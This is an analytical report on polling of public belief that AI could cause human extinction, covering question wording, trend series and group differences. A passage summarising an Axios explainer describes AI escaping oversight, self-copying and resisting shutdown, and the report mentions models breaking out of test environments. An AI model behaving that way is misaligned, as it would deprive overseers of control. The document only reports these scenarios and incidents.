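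As of September 2024, the institute had not repeated the odds experiment with superforecasters or AI experts. They would probably change their answers less than the public did, since superforecasters are used to working with probabilities and many experts had already formed a view. But the public's estimate fell 600,000-fold, so even a much smaller effect could matter. If the odds format made the superforecasters' estimate a thousand times lower, their 0.38% for extinction from AI by 2100 would become about 1 in 260,000. Karger thinks the public's change of answer is a reason to be cautious about relying on the specialists' percentages.

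### Percentages, frequencies and words

Researchers in risk communication have mostly studied how people react to probabilities they are given. *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (Schneider, Kerr and colleagues, 2023) reviews this work. People generally perceive a 5% chance as less risky than "1 in 20", and they tend to see "10 in 200" as riskier than "1 in 20", although all three are equal.

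This may help explain the institute's result. If odds make a risk feel larger than the equivalent percentage does, a person who senses only slight danger would choose a smaller probability when answering in odds. That matches the direction of the result, but a difference in how risky two equal numbers feel falls far short of explaining a factor of 600,000.

Schneider and colleagues note that frequencies may be more useful than percentages for chances below 1%, where percentages need decimals. They also warn against comparing risks with different denominators, because some readers wrongly think 1 in 700 is a greater chance than 1 in 500. In the institute's follow-up, a respondent who was very worried about AI and made the same mistake might have written an enormous X to express great danger. The institute would then have recorded that person as seeing almost no risk. How often this happened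 is unknown.

A survey could avoid the problem by fixing the denominator and asking for "X in 100 million", but this might introduce another bias. Price and Matthews (2009), in *From group diffusion to ratio bias*, studied people's tendency to judge themselves less likely to suffer a harm when more people are exposed to it, even when they know the probability. A large denominator might have a similar effect on judgements about extinction.

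Much smaller changes of format can matter too. *Effects of a relative-frequency elicitation question on likelihood judgment accuracy* reports three experiments in which college students answered general-knowledge questions and judged how likely they were to be right. Some gave a probability, and others said how many of 100 such questions they would get right. The second group tended to give lower and less scattered answers, and claimed certainty less often.

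Answers given in words are also hard to interpret, because people understand the same words differently. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that assesses climate science, uses "unlikely" for anything from 0% to 33%, a range that includes the median answers from both percentage surveys of the public. *The Measurement of Subjective Probability* (Haase, Renkewitz and Betsch, 2013) compared five answer formats in experiments where the true probabilities were known. The two numerical formats generally tracked the true probabilities better than the rating scales did. The events in the study had low or moderate probabilities, so the result may not apply to chances of one in millions.

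Describing a chance in words instead of numbers can also change people's decisions, and defining each phrase as a number wouldn't prevent this. Bodenberger and Thommes (2025), in *Words or Numbers?*, gave 200 people in the UK lottery tickets worth either 200 pence or nothing. Some participants read the chance of winning as a number, such as 75%, while others read a phrase, such as "likely". Everyone named the lowest price at which they would sell. When the chance was medium or high, those who read phrases accepted lower prices, even if they had translated the phrase into the intended number. The effect did not extend to low chances, so it may matter less for a risk that most people think is small.

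In April 2023, two months before its percentage poll, Rethink Priorities asked 2,444 people to rate in words how likely AI was to cause human extinction within 10 years and within 50. From their answers, it estimated that most American adults would choose either "not at all likely", the most common answer, or "slightly likely". About 9% would rate extinction from AI as at least moderately likely within 10 years, and 22% within 50.

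This April poll supports the idea that the public thinks the risk is very low more strongly than the June poll does, although the same organisation ran both, recruited through the same website and adjusted the results to match the American population. In April, 22% of adults thought extinction at least moderately likely within 50 years. In June, half of adults put the chance by 2100 at about 15% or higher. If opinions did not change between the polls and the 27 extra years made little difference, at least 28% of adults would answer the April question with slightly likely or not at all likely and the June question with about 15% or more.

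Those are two large assumptions, because the later deadline and the public warning of May 2023 could both have raised the June figures. Even so, one person could plausibly give both answers. "Slightly likely" reasonably describes a 15% chance or a 1% chance, so readers can't tell from the phrase which number people had in mind.

Rethink Priorities also considered whether people were hiding their views for fear of seeming unhinged or naive. It asked respondents to guess what share of Americans thought AI was at least moderately likely to cause human extinction within 10 years. The median guess was 13%, while 9% of respondents said they thought so themselves. The gap could mean that a few people were hiding their worry, or that people overestimate how worried others are.

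### What "concerned" can mean

Many polls ask about concern instead of likelihood. In spring 2023, the polling company YouGov asked Americans how concerned they were about the possibility that AI would cause the end of the human race. About 18% were very concerned and 28% somewhat concerned.

Rethink Priorities pointed out that when people are asked how concerned they are that AI could end the human race, they could answer based on likelihood, severity, worry or some mixture of these. Someone who thinks the chance is one in a million could truthfully answer "very concerned" because the outcome would be terrible, while someone who thinks it is 20%, but feels powerless and rarely thinks about it, could answer "not very concerned".

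Respondents also try to work out what a pollster wants to know. Few people would be comfortable telling a stranger they were "not at all concerned" about the death of everyone on Earth, even if they thought it would never happen. This probably makes reported concern somewhat higher than it would be if people took the question to be about likelihood.

Rethink Priorities asked about likelihood and worry separately. In its survey, 72% of adults said they worried only a little or not at all in their daily lives about the negative effects of AI, and fewer than 10% said they worried a lot or more. The question about worry covered every kind of harm from AI, including lost jobs, yet people expressed less worry than YouGov found when it asked about concern over extinction.

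Worry was also more strongly associated with expecting AI to be harmful on balance than with expecting it to cause extinction. When a poll finds widespread worry about AI, people may therefore be worried mostly about work and society.

### Wording in questions about benefits and policy

Questions about AI's overall effect can also give very different results. In January 2023, Monmouth University found that only 9% of Americans expected AI to do more good than harm. Three months later, Rethink Priorities put the figure at 48%. Monmouth had described AI as "computers that can think for themselves", which may have led people to imagine something hostile. Rethink Priorities also offered more answer options between good and harm. Rethink Priorities could not establish which of these differences, if either, caused the gap.

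The AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group, surveyed 1,007 likely voters in June 2026 through online panels that people choose to join. The survey, reported in *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), includes several comparisons of wording. It asked about federal oversight of advanced AI in eight ways, and support ranged from 59%, for a question about national-security testing, to 78%, for a choice between mandatory standards and no regulation. Because the questions covered different policies, the range reflects differences in policy as well as wording.

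The questions about data centres make a cleaner comparison, because the wording of the proposed ban stayed the same and only the alternative changed. Fifty-seven per cent of voters preferred a ban when the alternative was a local data centre with no rules specific to AI, compared with 38% when the data centre would be subject to safety, security and other rules.

Support for a ban on AI systems more powerful than today's fell even further, from 63% when the alternative was no regulation to 21% when it was mandatory standards. A headline could report either number as the share of Americans who want a ban, but either one alone would give readers a poor idea of what voters prefer.

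Another AI Policy Institute question combined likelihood with policy. About 84% of voters agreed that the risk of losing control of AI is serious and that Congress should make sure someone addresses it, but they had to accept or reject both parts together. A voter who thought the risk was small but favoured precautions might well have agreed, so the 84% doesn't measure how many voters think loss of control is likely.

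More voters supported oversight than opposed it in all eight versions of the question, though the level of support varied with the wording. This suggests that voters lean towards oversight, but a group with a different view of regulation might have written eight questions that produced less agreement.

### Rankings hold up better than numbers

How people rank risks seems to change less than the probabilities they give. In the experiment on causes of death, Lichtenstein and colleagues showed two groups different starting numbers. This changed the size of people's estimates but hardly changed which causes they thought were deadlier than others. On a logarithmic scale, the two groups' average estimates had a correlation of 0.98, where 1 would mean a perfect linear relationship.

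The extinction estimates hint at the same pattern. When people answered in percentages, their median estimate for extinction from any cause was 2.5 times their median for extinction from AI. When they answered in odds, it was twice the median for AI. Consistent respondents would rate extinction from any cause at least as likely as extinction from AI, so the order is unsurprising. The similar ratios suggest that people kept some sense of how AI compared with all dangers together, even though their absolute estimates were hundreds of thousands of times lower when given in odds. This is slim evidence because it compares only two outcomes.

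Polls about the causes of extinction give somewhat better evidence. YouGov asked Americans to rate how likely each of several causes was to end the human race. Nuclear weapons ranked highest among the specific causes, and AI ranked below an asteroid impact. Rethink Priorities asked people to pick the single most likely cause. Nuclear war came first, with 42%, while 4% chose AI, which again ranked below an asteroid impact. Since each person could choose only one cause, some of those who chose another may also have thought AI dangerous.

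A ranking of risks can stay the same when the question format changes and still be wrong. In the 1970s, strokes killed almost twice as many Americans as all accidents combined, but only 20% of the students Lichtenstein and colleagues asked knew that strokes killed more, as did 23% of a separate group from a women's civic organisation.

Rankings can also change with events. Both polls that placed AI below asteroids date from spring 2023, before the warnings of September 2026 reached a mass audience. They are good evidence that Americans then thought nuclear war more likely than AI to cause extinction, because two different ways of asking gave the same result. No particular probability has similar support, because the figures of 2%, 15% and 1 in 30 million each depend on how the question was asked. Quoting one of them as the public's estimate is misleading without the question that produced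 it.

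## Polls that ask how likely or how worrying in words

Since the warnings of September 2026, pollsters have asked Americans about the danger in words rather than percentages. In mid-September, 63% of adults said there was at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity. Two weeks later, another pollster reported that 73% were concerned about a threat to human survival. Both results are some evidence against the idea that the public thinks the chance is very low, but they don't show what probability people had in mind.

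### September 2026

Public First, a polling company based in London, questioned 2,064 American adults online from 13 to 15 September for the news outlet Politico. Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic had been in the news for less than a week. Respondents judged how great the risk was that advanced AI would eventually destroy humanity. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) gives the top three answers and a margin of error of 2.2 percentage points. The other figures come from Sputnik's *民调：大多数美国人认为人工智能毁灭人类的风险真实存在* (2026), a Chinese-language report by the Russian state news agency.

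| Risk that AI destroys humanity | Share of all adults | Share of those who answered |
|---|---|---|
| Almost certain | 17% | 20% |
| Significant | 20% | 24% |
| Moderate | 26% | 31% |
| Small | 15% | 18% |
| None | 7% | 8% |
| Could not answer | 15% | – |

Among those who answered, the median answer was "moderate". 22% of adults chose "small" or "none", the two answers that clearly fit the claim that the public's estimates are very low.

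The other answers are harder to interpret because "risk", like "concern", can refer to likelihood, severity or both. A surgeon might well call a 1% chance that a patient dies during an operation a significant risk, and a respondent could say the same of a 1% chance that AI kills everybody.

Suppose an analyst tries to turn the Politico answers into probabilities. The table shows two ways of doing so, with invented values.

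| Answer | Generous translation | Strict translation |
|---|---|---|
| Almost certain | 95% | 95% |
| Significant | 50% | 5% |
| Moderate | 20% | 1% |
| Small | 5% | 0.01% |
| None | 0% | 0% |
| **Resulting median** | **20%** | **1%** |
| **Resulting mean** | **38%** | **20%** |

The generous translation puts the typical American above the 15% median of Rethink Priorities' June 2023 poll, while the strict one puts them below the 2% that college graduates gave in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey. The Politico results give no reason to prefer either translation, so they can't show which of those surveys came closer to what people think.

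Polls that offer answers in words do help in interpreting the very high answers that pull up the mean in percentage surveys. A person who types 90 may have meant 9, but choosing "almost certain" can't result from that kind of typing error. Some of the 17% may have been expressing alarm, and others may have meant only that there is almost certainly some risk. Still, a sizeable minority of Americans picks the most extreme answer in words as well as in numbers, so careless typing is unlikely to explain all the very high percentages.

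Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) described the result as fear, although Public First had asked about the size of the risk. In the same poll, Public First asked whether AI leaders who warn of human extinction mean what they say. About half of Americans thought they did, while 26% thought the warnings were marketing.

Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, asked American adults how concerned they were that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival. It reports that 38% were very concerned, 35% somewhat concerned, 14% not so concerned and 11% not concerned at all. The phrase "could potentially" sets a low bar, because people had to accept only that such a threat was possible.

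Just 2% of Quinnipiac's respondents gave no opinion on this question, compared with 13% on whether AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives. People may find it easier to report a feeling about the end of the world than to weigh the good and bad effects of a technology on their own lives.

People without an opinion also account for most of the difference between the two headline figures, 63% and 73%. Without them, 74% of Politico's respondents saw at least a moderate risk and 74% of Quinnipiac's were at least somewhat concerned. The match may be a coincidence, since the questions were so different, but it shows that the ten-point difference means little.

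A third September poll, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), used an even lower threshold for harm. It found that most Americans worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people, which could mean anything from one injury to a massacre. No national poll from October or November appears to have asked about human survival again, so it is unknown whether September's level of concern lasted.

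### One question, repeated since 2023

Measuring a trend requires asking the same question at different times, and only YouGov has done so over several years. It asks Americans how concerned they are, if at all, about "the possibility that AI will cause the end of the human race on Earth".

| When | Sample | Very or somewhat concerned |
|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | 20,810 | 46% |
| November 2023 | 1,989 | 43% |
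| March 2024 | 1,073 | 39% |
| November–December 2024 | 1,110 | 36% |
| March 2025 | – | 37% |
| June 2025 | 1,112 | 43% |
| March–April 2026 | 1,099 | 45% |

The first figure is unusually well supported because YouGov checked it within days. Critics had pointed out that the original questionnaire mentioned "profound risks to society and humanity" just before asking about extinction. In a second poll of 1,000 adult citizens, from 7 to 11 April 2023, YouGov moved that passage later and listed AI alongside eight other possible causes of extinction. It also let people say that AI could not possibly end the human race, which 10% did. Again, 46% were concerned. The effects of these changes could have cancelled each other out, but people's answers do not seem very sensitive to what comes before the question.

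Concern then fell for about a year and a half, to a low of 36% (MarketingProfs, *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?*). YouGov's *How concerned, if at all, are you about the possibility that AI* (2023) gives the figure for November 2023, and YouGov also published the figure for March 2024. Concern recovered between March and June 2025 (YouGov, 2025). YouGov (2026) has the latest figure for adults as a whole.

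With samples of about 1,100, each figure could be off by around four points, and the difference between two figures by five or six. The fall from 46% to 36% and the later rise to 45% are therefore probably real. Most of the changes from one poll to the next could be due to chance, including the last one, from 43% to 45%. Over the three years, concern hardly changed, even though AI systems became far more capable.

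The share of people who were "not at all concerned" fell from 23% in November 2023 to 19% in March 2024 and 16% in spring 2026, while the share who were not sure rose from 11% to 18%. It looks as though some of the people who used to dismiss the idea now don't know what to think. Of the people who expressed a view, 48% were concerned in November 2023 and 54% in spring 2026. The November 2023 poll covered all adults and the later ones only citizens, which may have made a small difference.

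### Why other polls cannot extend the series

Quinnipiac found 73% of people concerned in September 2026, 28 points more than YouGov found in April, but this gap doesn't measure how much concern rose. Part of it comes from the answer "not sure", which 18% of YouGov's respondents chose. Even if all of them had been concerned, YouGov's total would have been only 63%. The other ten points must come from the wording, the way the two pollsters found and questioned people, or a real change of opinion. Nobody can separate these explanations without asking YouGov's question again.

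YouGov asked the question again, and the results suggest that wording matters a good deal. In September, YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* put concern at 61% among liberals and 44% among conservatives. For the national figure to reach Quinnipiac's 73%, people who are neither would have to be much more concerned than liberals. That is unlikely, because independents were the least concerned group in the spring. However, YouGov may have done its interviews before most of September's news.

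Naming a cause can also raise concern. In the second poll of April 2023, 43% of Americans were at least somewhat concerned about the end of the human race in general, but 66% were concerned about nuclear weapons causing it. YouGov attributes the difference to the conjunction fallacy, the tendency to judge a specific scenario more likely than the broader event that includes it.

The same thing may have happened in 2026. From 18 February to 1 March, YouGov asked 2,177 citizens about "a technology" ending the human race, and 41% were concerned. About a month later, 45% were concerned about AI, even though AI is itself a technology. The difference is small enough to be due to chance, but it is a good reason not to include the 41% in the AI series.

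A poll about likelihood cannot replace a missing poll about concern, because the two questions can produce different rankings. In April 2023, AI ranked fifth of the nine causes by concern, ahead of an asteroid impact, but seventh by likelihood.

Polls on AI in general are no substitute either, since different opinions about AI change at different times. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports on two surveys of largely the same Americans, in February–March and June–July 2026. Opposition to new data centres nearby rose from 49% to 61% between the surveys, but the share who expected AI to be bad for the country over the next ten years went from 42% to 39%, a change small enough to be due to chance.

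Individuals' answers were less steady than the totals. The Annenberg researchers compared what each person said about AI's effect on the country in the two surveys and found a correlation of 0.64, well short of a perfect 1. Many people changed their answers, but the changes largely cancelled out. This is common in surveys on subjects that people rarely think about, and it means that stable totals don't prove that people's opinions are settled.

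### How one poll finds a majority and another a quarter

Yahoo/YouGov (2025) surveyed 1,770 American adults from 23 to 27 October 2025, and 53% said it was somewhat or very likely that "AI will destroy humanity" (margin of error 3.1 points). The Argument, an American magazine, polled 3,008 registered voters from 29 May to 3 June 2026, and 27% said extinction from AI was likely.

Opinion is unlikely to have changed that much between the two polls. YouGov's own series stood at 43% before the first and 45% before the second, so if anything concern had risen.

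The difference between adults and registered voters cannot explain the 26-point gap either. Unregistered adults may well answer differently, but there are too few of them. If two thirds of American adults are registered, and 27% of those registered think extinction likely, then about 105% of unregistered adults would have to think so for the share of all adults to reach 53%, which is impossible.

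Differences in the deadline could explain all of the variation between poll results. In April 2023, YouGov asked the same people how likely the human race was to end, from any cause, within several different periods. 18% thought it at least somewhat likely within ten years, and 51% within a thousand. The statement "AI will destroy humanity" has no deadline, so a respondent can have the year 3000 in mind. Anyone who takes a question about extinction to mean the next few decades is answering a much narrower question.

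The word "destroy" probably mattered too, since people also use it for ruin short of death, as when they say that drink destroyed a man. Android Central's column on the Yahoo/YouGov poll, *AI can do a lot of things, but is 'kill all humans'*, shows how an ordinary reader might understand the phrase. The technology writer Jerry Hildenbrand says in it that he would have answered mostly as the majority did. He mentions extinction, but when he explains how AI could bring about "the fall of humanity", he describes a society flooded with convincing fakes, where everyone is still alive but only the people who reject all of it seem sane.

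In April 2023, YouGov asked how likely it was that AI would end the human race, and 44% thought this at least somewhat likely. That is nine points lower than the Yahoo/YouGov result two and a half years later. A change of opinion could explain some of the difference, although concern had not risen in that time.

The format of the Yahoo/YouGov question may also have inflated its result. Respondents rated several predictions about AI, at least five of which won a majority.

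| Prediction about AI | Somewhat or very likely |
|---|---|
| It will be able to do any intellectual task a human can | 64% |
| It will become too intellectually advanced for humans to control | 63% |
| It will keep improving but never surpass human intelligence | 61% |
| It will help solve problems such as cancer and climate change | 60% |
| It will destroy humanity | 53% |

At least 24% of respondents must have thought it likely both that AI would become too advanced to control and that it would never be more intelligent than people, since 63% and 61% add up to 124%. The two views are compatible, because a machine might escape control without being cleverer than its makers, but a simpler explanation is that many people used "somewhat likely" to mean "I can imagine that". Some people also tend to agree with whatever statement a pollster shows them. Either habit would push a frightening prediction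 above 50% as easily as a hopeful one. Android Central's headline that most Americans think AI "will destroy humanity one day" is therefore a much stronger claim than "somewhat likely" supports.

An option to say "not sure" also lowers the numbers. When pollsters leave it out or make it hard to find, people with no opinion must choose something else, and "somewhat likely" is an easy choice. In YouGov's spring 2026 poll, 18% chose "not sure" when asked about the end of the human race. Even if all of them had chosen "somewhat likely" instead, that would not account for the whole 26-point gap, so the option can explain only part of it.

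The deadline and the meaning of "destroy" are probably the main reasons for the gap, but no one has tested this by giving each wording to a random half of a sample. Until someone does, we can't say whether most Americans expect AI to end humanity.

### The age gap that disappeared

Comparing groups within a poll is more reliable than comparing different polls, because everyone in a poll answers the same question at the same time. But the groups most concerned in one year may not be the most concerned in another.

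In April 2023, 60% of American adults under 30 were at least somewhat concerned about AI ending the human race, compared with 30% of those aged 65 and over. Younger adults were also more likely to expect the human race to end soon from any cause. Among those under 30, 30% thought this at least somewhat likely within ten years, compared with 13% of the oldest group. However, concern about nuclear weapons and world war did not differ by age.

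By spring 2026 the age gap in concern about AI had gone. Concern was 43% among under-30s and 44% among over-65s, and highest, at 48%, among people aged 45 to 64. YouGov questioned only 283 people in the youngest group and 209 in the oldest, so either figure could be off by perhaps eight points, but errors of that size are far too small to hide a 30-point gap.

McClain and Park (2026), in *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*, report for the Pew Research Center that young adults' concern about AI has kept rising, and they highlight worry about lost jobs. The Annenberg survey of June and July 2026 found that 47% of people under 30 expected AI to be bad for the country, compared with 30% of those 65 and over. Young people are therefore more pessimistic than older people about AI in general but no more concerned that it will end the human race, so general pessimism is a poor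 guide to how fear of extinction varies with age.

One possible reason for the change is that AI is no longer used mainly by the young. Annenberg found that about two thirds of Americans aged 65 and over had used AI in the previous month. In 2023, 63% of people who used AI tools somewhat or very often were concerned about extinction, against 37% of those who never did. If using AI made people more concerned, the spread of chatbots among older people would have narrowed the gap by raising their concern. However, this cannot explain the drop among the under-30s, and use may not have caused the concern, because people who find AI powerful have a reason both to use it and to fear it.

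By contrast, people who use AI more are less pessimistic about it in general. In the Annenberg survey, 54% of people who had not used AI in the past month expected it to be bad for the country, compared with 29% of heavy users.

Some of the other differences between groups in YouGov's 2026 poll depend on which answers are compared. Americans with and without a college degree were about equally concerned (43% and 46%), but graduates were more likely to be "not at all concerned" (21% to 13%) and less likely to be unsure. Men and women hardly differed. Black and Hispanic respondents were more often "very concerned" (25% and 27%) than white respondents (14%), although the total share concerned in each of the three groups was within four points of the others. The poll included only about 150 Black and 150 Hispanic respondents, so this last pattern needs confirmation.

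### Liberals and conservatives

In 2023, similar shares of American liberals (42%) and conservatives (45%) were concerned that AI would end humanity. By September 2026, the share had risen to 61% among liberals but was almost unchanged among conservatives, at 44%.

It is unclear when this happened. In YouGov's poll of spring 2026, 52% of Democrats, 48% of Republicans and 38% of independents were concerned, so the two parties were only four points apart. The gap between liberals and conservatives may already have been wider, since each party contains moderates and ideology usually divides people more sharply than party does. It may also have grown over the summer, as AI companies disclosed that their models had broken out of test environments.

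Conservatives' level of concern about AI did not fall, even though President Trump has played down fears about it. His dismissals could still have kept conservatives from becoming as worried as liberals did, but no poll can show what they would have thought without them.

The size of the political gap also depends on the question. In the Politico poll, 70% of Kamala Harris's 2024 voters saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity, compared with 60% of Trump voters. The gap was much wider in a poll that YouGov ran for the Economist from 18 to 21 September. According to YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), 53% of Democrats called the risks of AI very serious, compared with 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans.

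The Economist figure includes only people who chose "very serious", and small differences in strength of feeling produce larger gaps at the top of a scale. The question also covers AI's risks in general, including some that divide the parties for other reasons. In the Annenberg survey, 58% of Democrats expected AI to be bad for the environment, compared with 37% of Republicans, so Democrats may be thinking partly of environmental harm when they answer. The gap between the parties on human survival is therefore probably smaller than the gap in polls on AI in general.

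### Outside the United States

Nearly all of these figures describe Americans. Most of the limited evidence from elsewhere comes from Britain, and it is not directly comparable with the American polls. On 10 September 2026, YouGov's *Do you think the possibility of artificial intelligence (AI) ending all human* (2026) asked Britons whether the end of all human life through AI was a "realistic or unrealistic prospect". This question does not measure concern or likelihood, and someone who puts the chance at 1% could reasonably give either answer.

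YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI*, which followed the September warnings, shows that worry has been rising in Britain too. This worry is about AI in general, so it does not mean more Britons expect AI to end humanity. To find out whether Americans are unusually worried about extinction, a pollster would have to ask people in several countries the same question, with the same deadline and answer options, in the same week.

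## The pathways people name

When asked how humanity might die out, most people name nuclear war, climate change or a pandemic. Fewer name AI, although the share of Americans who do has risen steeply since 2022. Pollsters either let people write in their own answers or offer a list of causes, and this choice can affect how often people name AI.

### In people's own words

An open question shows what people think of without prompting. In *British public perception of existential risks*, Elsey and Moss (2024) asked 1,452 British adults to list the three things they thought most likely to lead to human extinction in the next 100 years. A language model sorted the answers into categories, which the researchers checked. "Robots" counted as AI, but "technology" on its own did not.

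After adjusting the results to match the British population, Elsey and Moss estimated that 58% of adults would name climate change, 42% nuclear or other weapons of mass destruction, and 37% pandemics. Only 9% would name AI, close to the 10% for natural disasters such as storms and earthquakes but far below the 25% for asteroids and other cosmic events.

These shares are weak evidence of how likely respondents thought extinction from each cause was. Everyone had three blanks to fill, including people who thought extinction practically impossible, and about nine in ten respondents filled all three. A respondent may also have put the chance of extinction from AI at 10% but left AI out because three other causes seemed likelier.

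The Existential Risk Observatory, a nonprofit that tries to raise awareness of such dangers, has asked Americans almost the same question since December 2022, recruiting about 300 people through Prolific each time. It reports the results in *34% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk*.

| Survey | Share naming AI among three causes |
|---|---|
| December 2022 | 7% |
| April 2023 | 12% |
| April 2024 | 15% |
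| December 2025 | 24% |
| Summer 2026 | 34% |

The latest survey came before the warnings of September 2026. The Observatory suggests that faster AI progress and the summer's incidents with escaped models caused the latest rise.

The rise from 7% to 34% is too large to be due to chance, and the last increase, from 24% to 34%, is probably real too. The Observatory also thinks awareness is now growing faster than before, but samples of 300 are too small to show that. It calls its method rough because some participants contradict themselves or don't take the questions seriously. It also doesn't report adjusting its results to match the American population, so the trend is more reliable than the 34% figure.

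The Observatory counts people who name AI as "aware" of the risk and everyone else as "unaware". Readers of an earlier Observatory post objected that a participant may know the arguments about AI but think three other causes are more likely. They added that two people who put AI in their top three can disagree enormously about how likely extinction is. The Observatory accepted both points but doubted that either made much difference.

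It had also tried asking for probabilities. Many participants gave a number, sometimes a high one, even if they didn't see AI as a threat to human existence. So some of the Americans whose answers produced the 15% median in June 2023 may never have thought of AI as a cause of extinction until Rethink Priorities asked them.

### From a list

From 14 to 16 August 2025, YouGov asked 1,128 American adult citizens to pick up to three likely causes of human extinction from a list. AI and robots, listed as one item, came fifth with 16%, ahead of an extreme volcanic eruption or tsunami (15%) and a religious apocalypse (12%). A zombie apocalypse got 3%, which gives a rough idea of how many answers were jokes or mistakes.

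The table compares that poll with the British open question and with a British list question from 2023.

| Cause | Britain, own words, 2024 | Britain, list, 2023 | United States, list, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war (in 2024, any weapon of mass destruction) | 42% | 55% | 55% |
| Climate change | 58% | 38% | 34% |
| Pandemic | 37% | 29% | 26% |
| Asteroid (in 2024, any cosmic event) | 25% | 20% | 22% |
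| AI or robots | 9% | 17% | 16% |

In Britain, nearly twice as many people chose AI from a list as named it themselves. Most of YouGov's respondents seem to have picked only two causes from the list, which should have lowered the share for every cause and made the gap look smaller than it is.

Elsey and Moss offer two possible explanations. People may not think of AI until they see it on a list, and then find it plausible. Or they may think of it but leave it out for fear of looking silly, until they see from a pollster's list that it is an acceptable answer. Timing is a third possibility, because YouGov asked its question soon after the Center for AI Safety's statement made headlines, while Elsey and Moss asked theirs more than a year later.

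The American figures don't show the same pattern. In December 2025, 24% of the Observatory's participants named AI without prompting, while four months earlier 16% of YouGov's respondents had picked it from a list. The number of answers people gave could explain the difference. YouGov's respondents picked about 2.1 causes each, and if they had picked three at the same rate, AI's share would have been about 23%. This adjustment is crude, and the samples differ in other ways, but it suggests that many Americans no longer needed a list to remind them of AI.

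The number of answers people can pick affects AI's share in other polls too. When Rethink Priorities let Americans pick only one cause in April 2023, 4% picked AI. That figure leaves out anyone who would rank AI second or third.

Limiting how many choices people can make can also distort comparisons between groups. In YouGov's 2025 poll, 18% of Republicans and 12% of Democrats picked AI. A year later, when YouGov asked how concerned people were about AI ending humanity, liberals were much more concerned than conservatives. Opinions may have changed in between, and the six-point gap in 2025 could be due to chance. But 56% of Democrats had used one of their three choices on climate change, compared with 12% of Republicans, so Democrats had fewer choices left for AI. Elsey and Moss suspected a similar effect in Britain, where supporters of the right-wing party Reform UK tended to mention AI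 most and were less likely to mention climate change.

The answers people pick from a list also change with the news. YouGov's *Brits agree with Donald Trump* (2016) reported that 38% of Britons picked nuclear war. YouGov found that the share was 43% in January 2022 and 61% after Russia invaded Ukraine the following month. The shares for other causes hardly changed.

The share of Britons picking AI as a cause of human extinction rose from 5% in 2016 to 7% in February 2022 and 17% by mid-2023, according to YouGov's *There has been a 10pt increase* (2023). No other cause rose between February 2022 and mid-2023. Yet the share who expected an extinction event in their lifetime, about one in ten, was no higher than the year before.

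### What AI would actually do

A list that includes "robots / artificial intelligence" as a single item doesn't show what people imagine happening. The press has tried to fill in the details. In the week of Coxon's resignation, Axios published an explainer describing two broad paths to catastrophe, misuse and loss of control.

In one pathway, AI makes it easier for someone to create biological, chemical or other weapons. In another, an AI system escapes oversight, copies itself and resists being shut down. It might then cripple infrastructure with a huge cyberattack, or centralise power in a way that brings down civilisation. Axios also describes recursive self-improvement, in which an AI helps build much more powerful versions of itself before people can understand it. If such a system's goals conflicted with human ones, people might not be able to contain it in time.

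Misuse and loss of control can overlap. In one of Axios' scenarios, a rogue AI develops weapons for malicious people. The explainer describes weapons and a collapse of infrastructure but not how either would kill everyone on Earth, so a reader could accept every step in it and still doubt that the result would be extinction.

Axios did include reasons for doubt. It cited the 2026 International AI Safety Report, which judged that current systems could not cause humanity to lose control. To do so, they would have to become much better at planning over long periods, hiding what they do and resisting shutdown. Readers who remember only the scenarios will probably be more alarmed than those who also remember this passage.

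### People using AI, or AI acting alone

Later that month, the Quinnipiac University Poll asked Americans which concerned them more, people using AI to harm humanity or autonomous AI agents doing so. In response, 52% said people using AI and 33% said autonomous agents. Another 12% gave no opinion, and 2% volunteered that neither would harm humanity.

September's news had been full of stories about rogue AI agents, so people were not simply repeating the headlines in these answers. Perhaps misuse is easier to imagine because everyone has heard of criminals, terrorists and hostile governments, while an AI system that turns against people on its own is familiar mainly from films.

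Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist at Quinnipiac, said that Americans are "much more worried" about people using AI to do harm. The result shows that more people put misuse first, but not how much more it worries them. The 52% would include a respondent who feared only misuse as well as one who was terrified of both dangers and found misuse slightly worse.

Asking about each danger separately avoids this problem. Most Americans in the CBS News poll worried about AI models acting on their own, and even more had another worry. If a majority worries about autonomous AI but only a third puts it first, many of the people who chose misuse in Quinnipiac's poll probably fear autonomous AI too.

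Misuse also ranks near the top in more detailed lists. *What's scaring people about AI?*, by Travis M., describes a survey that the organisation Clearer Thinking ran in October 2025. In it, 403 people in the United States read descriptions of 16 possible problems with AI and rated their concern about each from "not at all" to "extremely". The most relevant problems ranked as follows.

| Rank of 16 | Problem |
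|---|---|
| 1 | Misinformation, including faked videos |
| 2 | Scams and manipulation |
| 3 | Authoritarian control |
| 4 | Loss of jobs |
| 6 | Autonomous weapons |
| 7 | Handing more and more control to AI |
| 12 | People passing off AI's work as their own |
| 13 | Superintelligence |

The top three concerns are all things that people do with AI. Superintelligence ranked one place below students and artists secretly using AI, even though participants had read that a superintelligence going wrong "could mean the end of all life on earth". The ratings below third place were close together, so the order of those two is weak evidence that participants worried less about superintelligence. The average participant was more than "somewhat concerned" about it.

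Surprisingly, participants found the end of life on Earth about as concerning as a student's fake essay. They may have thought superintelligence far less likely to do harm, which would support the claim that lay estimates of the chance of AI catastrophe are very low. But people may also worry most about harms they have already seen, and scams and faked videos are common.

Vigers and Lall, in *American Views on AI, National Security in 5 Charts*, report for Gallup that 87% of Americans think it at least somewhat likely that foreign governments will use AI to attack the United States within two decades. This doesn't show that Americans expect a catastrophe, because respondents could reasonably call it an attack if a hostile government used AI to break into a bank's computers.

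Americans also leaned against their country developing autonomous weapons, with 48% opposed and 39% in favour. When Gallup asked them to suppose that other countries had already developed such weapons, 53% were in favour and 32% opposed.

Neither survey shows how people compare cyberattacks and biological weapons, the two forms of misuse that experts discuss most. Clearer Thinking's list included neither, and Gallup's question covered every kind of attack by a foreign government. People may well fear an AI-designed virus more than a scam, but neither survey tested this.

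### Why naming the pathways raises the total

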